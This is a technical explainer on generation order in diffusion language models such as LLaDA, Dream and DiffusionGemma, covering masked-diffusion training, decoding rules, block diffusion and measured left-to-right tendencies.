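# Generation order in diffusion language models and what it means for control and safety

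## How left-to-right and denoising models write text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It writes by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models in use are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time, left to right, and predict each token from the tokens before it. Developers train a diffusion language model to restore corrupted text instead. It writes by starting from a stretch of fully corrupted text, called the canvas, and repairing it over several steps, each of which is one pass of the network over the canvas. The order in which it fills the positions is called the generation order. The procedure does not fix this order, so it can differ from the order of the words on the page.

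Generation order is easy to confuse with parallelism, which is the number of tokens the model fills per step, and with whether a filled position can still change. A model can fill positions in any order but only one per step, or it can fill twenty per step and never change any of them afterwards.

### The chain rule

Write a text of $L$ tokens as $x = (x^1, \dots, x^L)$. An autoregressive model computes its probability with the chain rule:

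$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

A left-to-right model computes the probability of the sentence "The cat drank milk" as the probability of "The" as first word, times that of "cat" after "The", times that of "drank" after "The cat", times that of "milk" after "The cat drank". Training raises these probabilities on real text, or equivalently lowers the sum of their negative logarithms. To write text, the model makes the same kind of predictions in order, running the network once per token.

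The chain rule is an identity that holds for any probability distribution and any order of the tokens. One could start with the probability that the fourth word is "milk", multiply it by the probability that the first is "The" given that the fourth is "milk", and continue with the other two words. Four tokens have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and under the true distribution of text all 24 products are equal. An autoregressive model learns the predictions for one of these orders.

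### Masked diffusion

In masked diffusion the corruption consists of blanks. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, is the plainest large example. For each training text $x_0$ the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then goes through the tokens and replaces each one, independently and with probability $t$, by a blank symbol, [MASK]. At $t = 0.1$ the text is almost whole, and at $t = 0.9$ very little of it remains. The network takes the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs, for every blank at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss is

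$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i = \mathrm{M}} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and M for the blank. The sum runs over the blanks only, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over training texts, masking rates and random draws of blanks.

Suppose $t = 0.5$ and the draw leaves "The [MASK] drank [MASK]". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "milk" a probability of 0.8, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.22. Their sum is 0.92, and dividing by $t$ doubles it to about 1.83.

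The factor $1/t$ corrects for the number of blanks. A text masked at rate $t$ has $tL$ blanks on average, so without the factor a lightly masked text would contribute very little to the loss. The factor gives the masking rates equal total weight on average. Per blank, it puts the most weight on nearly clean text, as Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Dream 7B*. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the whole loss as a weighted average of masked-language-modelling losses, the fill-in-the-gap task on which Google trained BERT in 2018. BERT used a fixed masking rate. Letting the rate range from 0 to 1 allows the model to write from nothing, because at $t = 1$ it learns to predict text when all of it is masked.

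*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares autoregressive and diffusion models that differ only in what they predict and how they use attention. The autoregressive model predicts the next token and uses causal attention, meaning that each position draws only on itself and the positions to its left. The diffusion model predicts the missing tokens, and each position can draw on the whole sequence.

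### Why the masked loss is an average over all orders

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that the masked loss equals the left-to-right loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens, even though the masked loss does not specify an order. The argument is short when the training examples are sorted by their number of blanks, as in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025).

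Take one particular set $S$ of $n$ blanks. At masking rate $t$, the chance that exactly these positions are blank is $t^n(1-t)^{L-n}$. Averaging over $t$, with the weight $1/t$ included, gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,t^{n}(1-t)^{L-n}\,dt = \frac{(n-1)!\,(L-n)!}{L!} = \frac{1}{n\binom{L}{n}}$$

and every blank in $S$ carries this weight in the loss. Now forget about masking rates. Shuffle the $L$ positions into a random order $\pi$ and fill them one at a time. When $n$ blanks remain, they are equally likely to be any of the $\binom{L}{n}$ sets of that size, and the next position to fill is equally likely to be any of the $n$. So the task "predict position $i$ while exactly $S$ is blank" comes up with probability $1/\left(n\binom{L}{n}\right)$, the same number as before. The weights agree for every set and every blank, and therefore

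$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\!\left(x_0^{\pi(l)} \mid x_0^{\pi(<l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi(l)$ is the $l$-th position in the order, $\pi(<l)$ stands for the positions before it in that order, and the average weights all $L!$ orders equally. Using only the order 1, 2, …, $L$ instead of averaging gives the ordinary autoregressive loss.

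A masked diffusion model is a single network trained on every writing order at once. "The cat drank milk" can be written in 24 orders, and strict left to right is one of them, with no special weight. The orders share many predictions. Predicting "milk" from the other three words occurs in 6 of the 24, and predicting "cat" from only "The" occurs in 2. If each distinct prediction is counted once, the sentence provides 32 fill-in tasks, compared with 4 for a left-to-right model.

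*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) compares the left-to-right and any-order objectives on the same architecture and finds that the any-order version learns markedly more slowly at the start. A perfect model would reach the same loss in every order, equal to the entropy of the data. Real networks do not reach it, and they generally assign different probabilities to the same text when they predict its tokens in different orders. Ou and colleagues suggest viewing an any-order model as an ensemble of autoregressive models that share their weights.

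The equivalence also applies to writing one token at a time. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows that with infinitely many steps, no two tokens are filled in at the same moment, so each run follows a single order. Working systems use far fewer steps, so they can fill in several tokens at once.

### Writing from a blank canvas

To write, LLaDA places a row of blanks after the prompt and runs the corruption backwards, from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. The user sets the number of blanks and steps, for example 512 blanks and 256 steps, or two tokens per step. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank. The system commits some of these predictions, meaning it writes them into the row so that later steps condition on them, and leaves the other positions blank. In standard masked diffusion, a committed token does not change afterwards.

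The table shows how both methods write "The cat drank milk". In the diffusion columns, the system keeps the network's highest-confidence predictions.

| After step | Autoregressive | Diffusion, one token per step | Diffusion, two tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] |
| 1 | The | The [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] | The [MASK] [MASK] milk |
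| 2 | The cat | The [MASK] [MASK] milk | The cat drank milk |
| 3 | The cat drank | The [MASK] drank milk | |
| 4 | The cat drank milk | The cat drank milk | |

The probabilities in this walkthrough of the third column are invented but plausible. On the empty canvas, the network gives "The" 0.80 in the first position, "milk" 0.55 in the fourth, and lower probabilities to its top candidates for the second and third, so it writes "The" first. "Milk" then rises to 0.60, the highest probability among the remaining blanks, so the network writes it next. That raises "drank" to 0.85, since few verbs fit before "milk". "Cat" comes last, so the generation order is 1, 4, 3, 2.

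The method in the last column takes half as many steps, but the network chooses "cat" and "drank" in the same pass, so neither choice can depend on the other.

### Decoding rules

The network predicts probabilities for every blank, and a separate decoding rule determines which blanks to commit. The training theory calls for a random rule. When the masking rate drops from $t$ to $s$, each blank stays blank with probability $s/t$, whatever the network predicts there. Confidence-first decoding, which LLaDA adopted from the image generator MaskGIT, commits the positions where the top prediction has the highest probability. A third option is to force a left-to-right order, either strictly, by always committing the leftmost blank, or loosely, by dividing the canvas into blocks and finishing each before starting the next.

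(The LLaDA paper calls its confidence-first rule "low-confidence remasking". The tokens that go back to blank under this rule are predictions from the current step that the system never committed. Remasking in the stricter sense, returning a committed position to the blank state, is a different operation.)

The choice of rule can have a surprisingly large effect. Nie and colleagues tested three rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using 512 blanks and 256 steps. The third rule also used blocks of 32 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base model and by the version tuned to follow instructions.

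| Decoding rule | LLaDA 8B Base | LLaDA 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Confidence-first over the whole canvas | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Confidence-first within left-to-right blocks | 64.4 | 73.8 |

Setting the generation order by confidence raises the base model's score by twelve points but severely hurts the instruction-tuned model. During tuning, the developers padded short responses with EOS, the token that marks the end of a response, and trained the model to predict this padding too. The tuned model therefore produces far too many EOS tokens when confidence alone sets the order. Generating the text in blocks from left to right fixes this, because the model can't fill in the end of the response until it has filled in the earlier blocks. Blocks make almost no difference to the base model, which never trained on such padding.

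Confidence-first rules need not commit a fixed number of tokens. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, commit every blank whose top prediction clears a threshold, so parallelism rises and falls with the difficulty of the text. Their 100-billion-parameter model averages 3.64 tokens per pass with a strict threshold and 5.93 with a lax one, and its mean benchmark score slips from 73.5 to 72.3. (The system can also overwrite tokens it has already placed, which makes the lax setting less risky.)

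A model's confidence can also set the order for scoring text that already exists. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) score each multiple-choice answer by starting from a blank and revealing the answer's actual tokens one at a time. At each step they reveal the token to which the model gives the highest probability, and they add up the log probabilities. On three benchmarks this beat the usual likelihood estimate by 0.6 to 2.3 points. The score uses a single order that is easy for the model, whereas the training loss averages over all orders.

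### Block diffusion and the KV cache

Generating blocks from left to right also saves computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, each position has two vectors, a key and a value, that other positions use through attention. Under causal attention, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones to its left. Later text cannot change them, so the system computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. An autoregressive model therefore does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

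Full-canvas diffusion models can't reuse cached keys and values exactly. Every position attends to every other in both directions, so each newly committed token changes the keys and values everywhere, including those of the prompt. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) surveys the workarounds, which are approximations. Fast-dLLM, for example, reuses slightly stale keys and values and refreshes them at block boundaries.

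Block diffusion restores an exact cache. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, split the text into $B$ blocks and apply the chain rule to blocks instead of tokens:

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\;p(x^2 \mid x^1)\,\cdots\,p(x^B \mid x^1, \dots, x^{B-1})$$

where $x^b$ now stands for block number $b$ instead of a single token. Each factor is a small diffusion model. The system fills a block with blanks and denoises it with attention running both ways inside the block but only backwards to earlier blocks. Then it passes the finished block through the network once more, stores its keys and values, and opens the next block. The text can grow to any length, whereas full-canvas diffusion has to fix the length in advance.

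Changing the block size moves a model between the two families. The model does ordinary masked diffusion when a block covers the whole text, and autoregression when each block is one token. Arriola and colleagues found that their one-token model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 25.56, when it should have matched an autoregressive model's 22.88. Random masking hides only half the tokens on average, so each training batch carried half the signal and the updates were noisier. The gap disappeared when they masked every token every time.

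Block diffusion generates blocks from left to right and allows any order only within a block. A four-token text split into blocks of two can therefore be generated in only 4 of the 24 possible orders. *Set Diffusion* (2026) describes this rigidity as a drawback, because no block can start before the previous one ends and the model cannot fill gaps at arbitrary places.

Some models are trained in blocks, while others, such as LLaDA, only decode in blocks. LLaDA's network was trained with attention over the full sequence and still needs it, as *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) points out, so decoding it in blocks imposes the order without allowing exact caching.

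### Uniform diffusion and DiffusionGemma

Uniform diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of leaving blanks, so the example might become "The piano drank seven". Nothing marks "piano" and "seven" as wrong, so the network has to evaluate every position, including the intact ones, and any token can change at any step. The any-order theorem applies only to masking, because without blanks there is no record of which positions are still to be generated.

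The main example is DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in June 2026. The launch post by O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), *DiffusionGemma*, advertised text generation up to four times faster. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model writes in canvases of 256 tokens and takes at most 48 steps on each, with an average of about 12. That is about 20 tokens per step.

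A canvas starts as 256 random tokens. At each step the network produces a probability distribution for every position, and the sampler draws a candidate token from each. It then computes the entropy of each distribution,

$$e^i = -\sum_{v} p^i(v)\log p^i(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. The sampler ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts candidates down the list for as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. At least one candidate therefore gets through at every step. All other positions receive fresh random tokens. They do not start again from zero, because the network also takes in its own predictions from the step before.

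Denoising stops early when both the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as one step earlier. Code tends to need fewer steps than ordinary prose, and difficult coding problems need more steps than easy ones.

This is a confidence-first rule that uses entropy instead of top probability, but acceptance is provisional. A token accepted at one step can lose that status at the next, and it becomes permanent only when the canvas is finished. The system then runs the 256 tokens through the network with causal attention, adds their keys and values to the KV cache, and begins a new canvas. DiffusionGemma is therefore also a block diffusion model, with large blocks and random tokens where LLaDA has blanks.

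Continuous diffusion, another branch, represents tokens as vectors and refines the vectors at all positions together, so no position is simply filled or empty during generation. Research on it nearly stopped after 2023 and resumed in 2026 (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*).

### The models that recur

Five models or families account for most of the experiments on generation order.

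- LLaDA (February 2025) has 8 billion parameters and uses masked diffusion over the full canvas; its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.
- Dream (2025) has 7 billion parameters and also uses masked diffusion over the full canvas; its developers converted it from the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B.
- iLLaDA (June 2026) is a second LLaDA of the same size, trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens; it writes by appending blocks of blanks and decoding each one confidence-first.
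- LLaDA 2.x (2.0 in December 2025, 2.1 in February 2026) comes in sizes of 16 and 100 billion parameters and uses block diffusion; Ant Group converted it from its autoregressive Ling models.
- DiffusionGemma (June 2026) has 25 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token, and uses uniform diffusion; Google DeepMind converted it from the autoregressive Gemma 4.

Conversion has become the usual way to make a block diffusion model, as *MAGE* (2026) observes, mainly because it saves most of the training cost. It also carries over features of left-to-right models. An autoregressive network uses the internal state at each position to predict the token one place to the right, and Ye and colleagues deliberately kept this offset in Dream. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) built *LLaDA2.0* from the Ling models, which they treated as block diffusion models with a block size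 of 1. They raised the block size through 4, 32 and 64 to 4,096, trained at length on whole sequences, and then reduced it to a small size such as 32 so that the cache would work. DiffusionGemma can still write autoregressively, and its scores in that mode fall between those of its diffusion mode and the original Gemma 4.

LLaDA and iLLaDA did not inherit weights from a left-to-right model, so if they also tend to write left to right, inherited weights cannot fully explain the tendency. iLLaDA is also strong enough to make this test worthwhile. Its base version averages 63.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA averages 67.1 and Qwen2.5 averages 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute this gap largely to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received.

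## Measuring generation order, and what the measurements show

A masked diffusion model can fill its canvas in any order, so researchers have to measure which order it uses. They can easily log the step at which the model commits each token and compare it with the token's position in the text. Turning this log into a number is harder because the model may commit several tokens in one step, which leaves their relative order undefined, and because many tokens on the canvas are padding that readers never see.

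### Kendall's tau and Average Finalization Parallelism

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use one number for order and another for parallelism. Let $c_i$ be the step at which the system commits token $i$, counting tokens from the left. Take any two tokens. The pair is concordant if the left one came first, discordant if the right one came first, and tied if both came in the same step. A text of $n$ tokens has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and with $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, Kendall's tau is

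$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

It equals 1 for strict left-to-right writing, −1 for strict right-to-left writing, and about 0 when the order has nothing to do with position. Average Finalization Parallelism (AFP) is the number of tokens divided by the number of distinct steps that committed at least one:

$$\mathrm{AFP} = \frac{n}{\left|\{c_1, \dots, c_n\}\right|}$$

An autoregressive model has an AFP of 1. AFP does not depend on the hardware, which is an advantage over tokens per second.

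Suppose a system commits the tokens of a five-token text at steps 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, listed by token position from left to right. Only the third and fourth tokens are out of order, so nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant. That gives $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$ and an AFP of 5/5 = 1. Now suppose the steps are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Two pairs are tied and the other eight are concordant, so $\tau = (8-0)/10 = 0.8$ again, even though no token was committed before one to its left. The AFP is now 5/3 ≈ 1.67.

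The tie-corrected version, tau-b, makes the denominator smaller when pairs are tied. With $T$ tied pairs it is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N\,(N - T)}}$$

The first run has no ties and keeps its 0.8. The second rises to $8/\sqrt{10 \times 8} = 0.89$. The correction is only partial, since a run with ties scores below 1 even if no pair is reversed. If a share $s$ of the pairs is tied, the highest possible value is $1 - s$ for tau and $\sqrt{1-s}$ for tau-b. Both measures therefore fall somewhat as parallelism rises, even if the order stays perfect, so they should be read alongside the share of ties.

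### AR-ness

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier measure. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter masked diffusion model on 130 billion tokens of code and measured how closely its decoding resembled that of an autoregressive model. They called this property AR-ness and defined two forms of it, each with an adjustable whole number $k$. Global AR-ness@$k$ is the share of steps at which the system commits one of the $k$ leftmost blanks. Local AR-ness@$k$ is the share of steps at which the new token and the $k$ tokens committed just before it form an unbroken run in reading order. Both are 1 for an autoregressive model.

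The two forms can give very different values. In the five-token run with steps 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the system picks the leftmost blank four times out of five, so global AR-ness@1 is 0.8. But after the first token, only one step in four moves to the position directly right of the last one, so local AR-ness@1 is about 0.25. Global AR-ness@1 can also differ sharply from other measures of order. Suppose a system leaves the first of 100 positions blank until the end, perhaps because the opening word is hard to choose, and fills the rest from left to right. Its global AR-ness@1 is 0.01, because 99 of the 100 steps skip the leftmost blank, but its global AR-ness@2 is 1 and its Kendall's tau is 0.96. A low global AR-ness@1 could therefore come from a disordered run or from a single position that stays blank until late in the run.

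Zhong and colleagues object that AR-ness depends on the choice of $k$ and mixes order with parallelism. The objection is fair, but the five-token runs show that their uncorrected tau also mixes the two.

*DiffuCoder* reports both scores nearer to 1 than to 0, though a good share of tokens came neither from the leftmost blank nor from the position next to the last commit. The Apple researchers who built the model also found that code gave lower global AR-ness than math, and that the order changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how often a system picks tokens other than the most likely one. In an autoregressive model, temperature affects only which tokens appear. When Gong and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 1.2, their model also became freer in where it wrote next. Reinforcement learning on coding problems loosened the order further. Measured generation order therefore depends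 on the particular model and its settings, and is not fixed by the architecture.

### The size of the order bias

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, measured global AR-ness@1 for the two best-known open models, LLaDA and Dream. With confidence-first decoding, LLaDA scored 0.73 and Dream 0.92. Further training on long worked solutions to math problems raised the scores to 0.81 for LLaDA and 0.93 for Dream. Fast-dLLM, a method for faster decoding, also raised them, to 0.87 for LLaDA and 0.94 for Dream. Committing positions at random brought the score close to zero.

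Inherited weights can't explain LLaDA's score of 0.73, because it has none. Li and colleagues had to decode LLaDA block by block to get valid answers, and working through the blocks from left to right raises the score, but the effect is small. A system that fills a block of 32 positions in random order picks the leftmost blank about 13 percent of the time, so most of the 0.73 must come from the model and its confidence.

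*Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) compares LLaDA more closely with SDAR, an 8-billion-parameter block diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one. Both models wrote solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in blocks of 32 tokens. They committed one token per step, most confident position first, so the order had no ties. A strictly left-to-right model would commit position $s$ of the block at step $s$. SDAR did this in 39 percent of its commits and LLaDA in 27 percent, compared with 3 percent for a random order. SDAR was within two positions of $s$ in 75 percent of its commits and LLaDA in 70 percent, compared with 15 percent for a random order.

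Exact matching is a strict test, because skipping one blank puts every later token one place ahead until the model fills that blank. The wider margin is more informative here, and under it the converted model and the one trained from scratch differ little. SDAR was still the more sequential of the two on both forms of AR-ness, at every $k$ that Hou and Kwok tested.

In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) gave the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and had it write 128 more in blocks of 32, one token per step, without correcting tokens already written. In the first block, excluding EOS tokens, confidence-first order had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with left-to-right order. The correlation was 0.81 for a variant that first commits the position with the widest gap between its two best candidates.

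Spearman's coefficient correlates the ranks instead of counting pairs, and it is usually higher than Kendall's. The five-token run with one swap has a Spearman of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8. On longer texts, a Spearman of 0.89 tends to go with a tau of around 0.7, so Yao's figure does not indicate a stronger lean toward reading order than a tau of 0.8 would. The departures from reading order were mostly small. In one of Yao's examples, the model wrote the whole block in order except for swaps between a few neighbouring positions.

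### The same text has different probabilities in different orders

Real networks, unlike a perfect model, give the same text different probabilities in different orders. Yao measured these differences in LLaDA 2.1, using the same 1,000 web texts. This time the continuation was fixed, and the model only assigned a probability to each actual token as the procedure revealed the tokens in different orders.

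Left-to-right order gave an average log probability of −3.00 nats (natural-log units) per token, while the lowest average for any order was −3.49. With a difference of 0.49 nats, the average token was about 1.6 times as probable in left-to-right order as in the lowest-scoring order. Over a continuation of 128 tokens, the difference adds up to 63 nats. The network's predictions are therefore not consistent with a single probability distribution over texts.

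The low end of the range comes from an order that Yao included as a worst case. At every step, it reveals the token to which the model gives the lowest probability, which is possible only when the text is already known. At the high end, revealing the most probable token first scored almost the same as left to right. The 0.49 nats is therefore the difference between good orders and a deliberately bad one, and two sensible decoding rules would differ by much less. The order also varied only within blocks of 32 tokens, so the size of the range over a whole canvas remains unknown.

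### Order by task in a 100-billion-parameter model

Zhong and colleagues ran the broadest study, testing eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks in six areas: knowledge, math, reasoning, language understanding, coding, and agentic tasks (calling tools or coordinating other programs). They analyzed generation order in only one of the models, the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA 2.0.

This model always writes its blocks from left to right, so tau over a whole response would reveal little about the order within blocks. If a response has ten blocks of 32 tokens, each filled in random order, about 90 percent of all token pairs lie in different blocks and are automatically concordant. Tau is then about 0.90, even though the model has no order preference within blocks. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by computing tau within each block.

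Average tau was above 0.8 on math, reasoning and code, and lower on agentic and language-understanding tasks. The 0.8 figure understates the agreement in order, because ties lower uncorrected tau. At three tokens per step, a block of 32 has about 31 tied pairs out of 496, or 6 percent, which caps uncorrected tau at 0.94. A value of 0.8 then means only about 7 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Three tokens per step is a realistic rate, because the 16-billion-parameter version of the same model averaged 3.34 over eleven benchmarks, ranging from 1.76 on instructions with checkable requirements to 5.98 on graduate-level science questions.

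The tokens that the 100-billion-parameter model committed together were mostly line breaks, punctuation, brackets, formatting symbols and stock transitions. These tokens hardly depend on each other, so choosing them in the same pass does little harm. Correct answers had a higher AFP than wrong ones. On knowledge and math questions, parallelism rose during correct answers but stayed flat during wrong ones. The decoding rule commits every token above a confidence threshold, so a higher AFP largely reflects greater model confidence.

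Order also changed over the course of the response. Tau stayed high throughout on reasoning tasks, while on code it rose and then fell. In every area, tau dropped in the final block, where the model first commits the EOS tokens at the end and then fills the gap before them. The stopping point is therefore fixed before the last sentence is written.

Zhong and colleagues also found short dips in tau at transitions, such as the move from reasoning to final answer, or from one multiple-choice option to the next. They suggest that the model places markers there to plan the layout of what follows. This is possible, but the evidence is a handful of cases, and a more ordinary explanation also fits them. List markers and line breaks are easy to predict, so a confidence threshold allows many of them to be decoded in the same step, and these ties lower uncorrected tau. In their captions, they describe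 several of these spots as the most parallel in the text.

The same doubt applies to the most extreme result. Some responses repeated themselves until they reached the 32,000-token limit. In these, AFP was five to seven times the normal rate and tau was near zero. If a system commits a whole block in one step, all pairs are tied and uncorrected tau is exactly 0. A tau near zero can therefore mean either that the system committed tokens in no particular order or that it committed them in very few steps. The second explanation seems at least as likely for repeated text.

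A table breaks the results down by word type. On knowledge questions, the averages were 3.3 for numbers, 3.6 for proper nouns, 4.6 for punctuation, 4.8 for nouns, 5.6 for verbs and 6.3 for adjectives. These values fit generation steps much better than positions inside the block, as the caption describes them, because positions in a block of 32 would average about 16. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model builds a skeleton first and adds the details later. Some of the pattern could still come from placement, because words that tend to stand near the start of a block also come early under strict left-to-right writing.

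The paper's most quoted claim about order is that, in Sudoku, the model fills the easy blanks first and uses them to work out the hard ones. Confidence-first decoding would be expected to produce this order, since only one digit fits in an easy blank. But the detailed Sudoku results give accuracy scores and no measurements of order, so the claim is less well supported than the figures for math and code.

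### DiffusionGemma: a partial lean

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured generation order in DiffusionGemma. They added a recorder to the part of Google's code that accepts tokens, without changing that code's behavior, and noted the first step at which it accepted a token at each position. They ran 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, five times per prompt, for 600 responses.

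The paper calls DiffusionGemma a masked model, although Google says it uses uniform diffusion. The measurement is still valid, but "commit" here means only the sampler's first, provisional acceptance of a position.

The table gives their results. The last column shows the share of untied pairs in reading order, calculated from their figures by adjusting tau-b to exclude ties. It is approximate because the calculation uses averages.

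| Task | Tau-b (95% interval) | Tokens per step | Pairs tied | Untied pairs in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.57) | 25.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | 23.0 | 49% | 80% |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) | 19.8 | 19% | 84% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) | 5.8 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | 12.6 | 11% | 77% |
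| JSON | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) | 8.5 | 72% | 46% |

On the first five tasks, tau-b lies between 0.43 and 0.60, so generation clearly tends to run left to right but is far from strictly ordered. Ties account for much of the difference among the five. The two code benchmarks have tau-b values of 0.43 and 0.60, but they are only four points apart among pairs that did not tie. Open-ended writing is in the middle by tau-b but has the loosest order of the five once ties are excluded.

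JSON, a format for structured data made of braces, field names and values, is the exception. Most of its pairs are tied, and only about half of the rest are in reading order. This fits the lower tau that Zhong and colleagues found on agentic tasks, where much of the output is tool calls in a fixed format. When the format dictates most of the text, there is little reason to write the opening brace before the closing one.

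Code does not rank consistently against math. It was less sequential than math in DiffuCoder, but in DiffusionGemma one code benchmark was less sequential than math and the other was more sequential.

Asaria and colleagues compared these values with an artificial run that commits 16 tokens at a time in perfect left-to-right blocks. This run would have a tau-b of 0.94 to 0.96 on the four tasks with longer answers, so DiffusionGemma does not just write block by block from left to right. They attribute much of the gap to ties, which leave the order of some tokens unresolved. That seems to overstate the effect of ties on math, where 28 percent of the pairs are tied. A run with that many ties and no reversals could still reach about 0.85, so the rest of the drop to 0.51 must come from tokens committed out of order. On HumanEval, ties could account for nearly half the gap. The comparison is useless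 for short factual answers, because they mostly fit into one block and the artificial run scores only 0.41, below the real model.

The apparent order also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Asaria and colleagues grouped the positions into bins, dated each bin by its earliest commit, and computed tau-b between bins. On math, it rose from 0.59 with bins of 4 tokens to 0.64, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.91 as the bins doubled in size up to 64, because disorder within a bin isn't counted. They had concluded from a smaller first run that the model wrote in blocks of 16, but withdrew this when the full set of bin sizes showed a smooth rise with nothing special at 16. The same runs can therefore make DiffusionGemma look almost autoregressive with 64-token bins and only loosely ordered at the token level.

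### Padding, withdrawn commitments and pooled tasks

Padding distorts tau-b the most. Suppose a model writes "The cat drank milk" on a canvas of eight positions. It fills the four spare positions with EOS in the first step and then writes the four words from left to right, one per step. The words supply 6 concordant pairs, but all 16 pairs of a word and an EOS token are discordant, so tau-b is −0.40, as if the model had written the sentence backwards. Asaria and colleagues ran into this problem with DiffusionGemma, whose tau-b was about −0.9 with padding included. All their reported figures leave padding out.

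Leaving out padding is right if the question is how the visible text came about, but it hides when the model fixed the answer's length. Yao shows a short answer in which LLaDA 2.1 first writes three words in order. At the fourth step, it commits the last position in the block to EOS, with a probability of only 0.50. It then fills the neighbouring positions with EOS from right to left, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.97, until seventeen positions are closed, and returns to the middle of the answer only at step 22. The words in such a run are generated in close to left-to-right order, but the model fixes the answer's length while most of the answer is still missing. Over all 1,000 prompts, EOS made up 2.4 percent of the output under strict left-to-right decoding and 7.9 percent under confidence-first decoding, so decoding order affects how much the model writes. Reporting the figure both with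 and without padding would cover both the visible text and the choice of length.

If a system accepts a token at step 2, rejects it at step 5 and accepts another in its place at step 9, either step 2 or step 9 is a defensible date for that position. In the 600 DiffusionGemma responses, the sampler withdrew an acceptance 4,524 times, and only 220 responses had no withdrawals. Half the responses had two or fewer, but the average was 7.5, so a minority of responses account for most of the withdrawals. Asaria and colleagues date each position by its first acceptance. When they recomputed tau-b on only the 220 stable responses, it rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for math, fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for HumanEval, and barely changed for facts and JSON. This check is reassuring but not decisive, because responses without withdrawals are probably the easier ones. A direct test would date positions in the same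 responses by their last acceptance.

Pooling tasks can produce a figure that describes none of them. The simple average of the six tau-b values is 0.41, which is far above the value for JSON and below the values for all the other tasks. The study of DiffusionGemma shows the problem most clearly in a different analysis, which tested whether confident responses are more often correct. On math, the correct response had the higher confidence in 75 percent of comparisons between a correct and a wrong response. On factual questions the share was 47 percent, no better than chance. When Asaria and colleagues pooled the tasks, it was 44 percent, which would suggest that confidence is a slight sign of error. Tasks differ in how hard they are and in how confident the model usually is, and comparisons across tasks pick up those differences. The same could happen to a pooled measure of order. To avoid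 a similar distortion, Zhong and colleagues kept the looping responses separate, because the few that occurred were long enough to dominate the averages.

### What "roughly sequential" can mean

With these cautions, the measurements agree reasonably well. Under confidence-first decoding, models generate ordinary prose, math and code mostly from left to right, with local departures. This tendency is strong in LLaDA 2.0, LLaDA 2.1 and Dream but only moderate in DiffusionGemma, which commits far more tokens per step. Any finer ranking would be a guess, because nobody has measured all four models with the same statistic on the same prompts.

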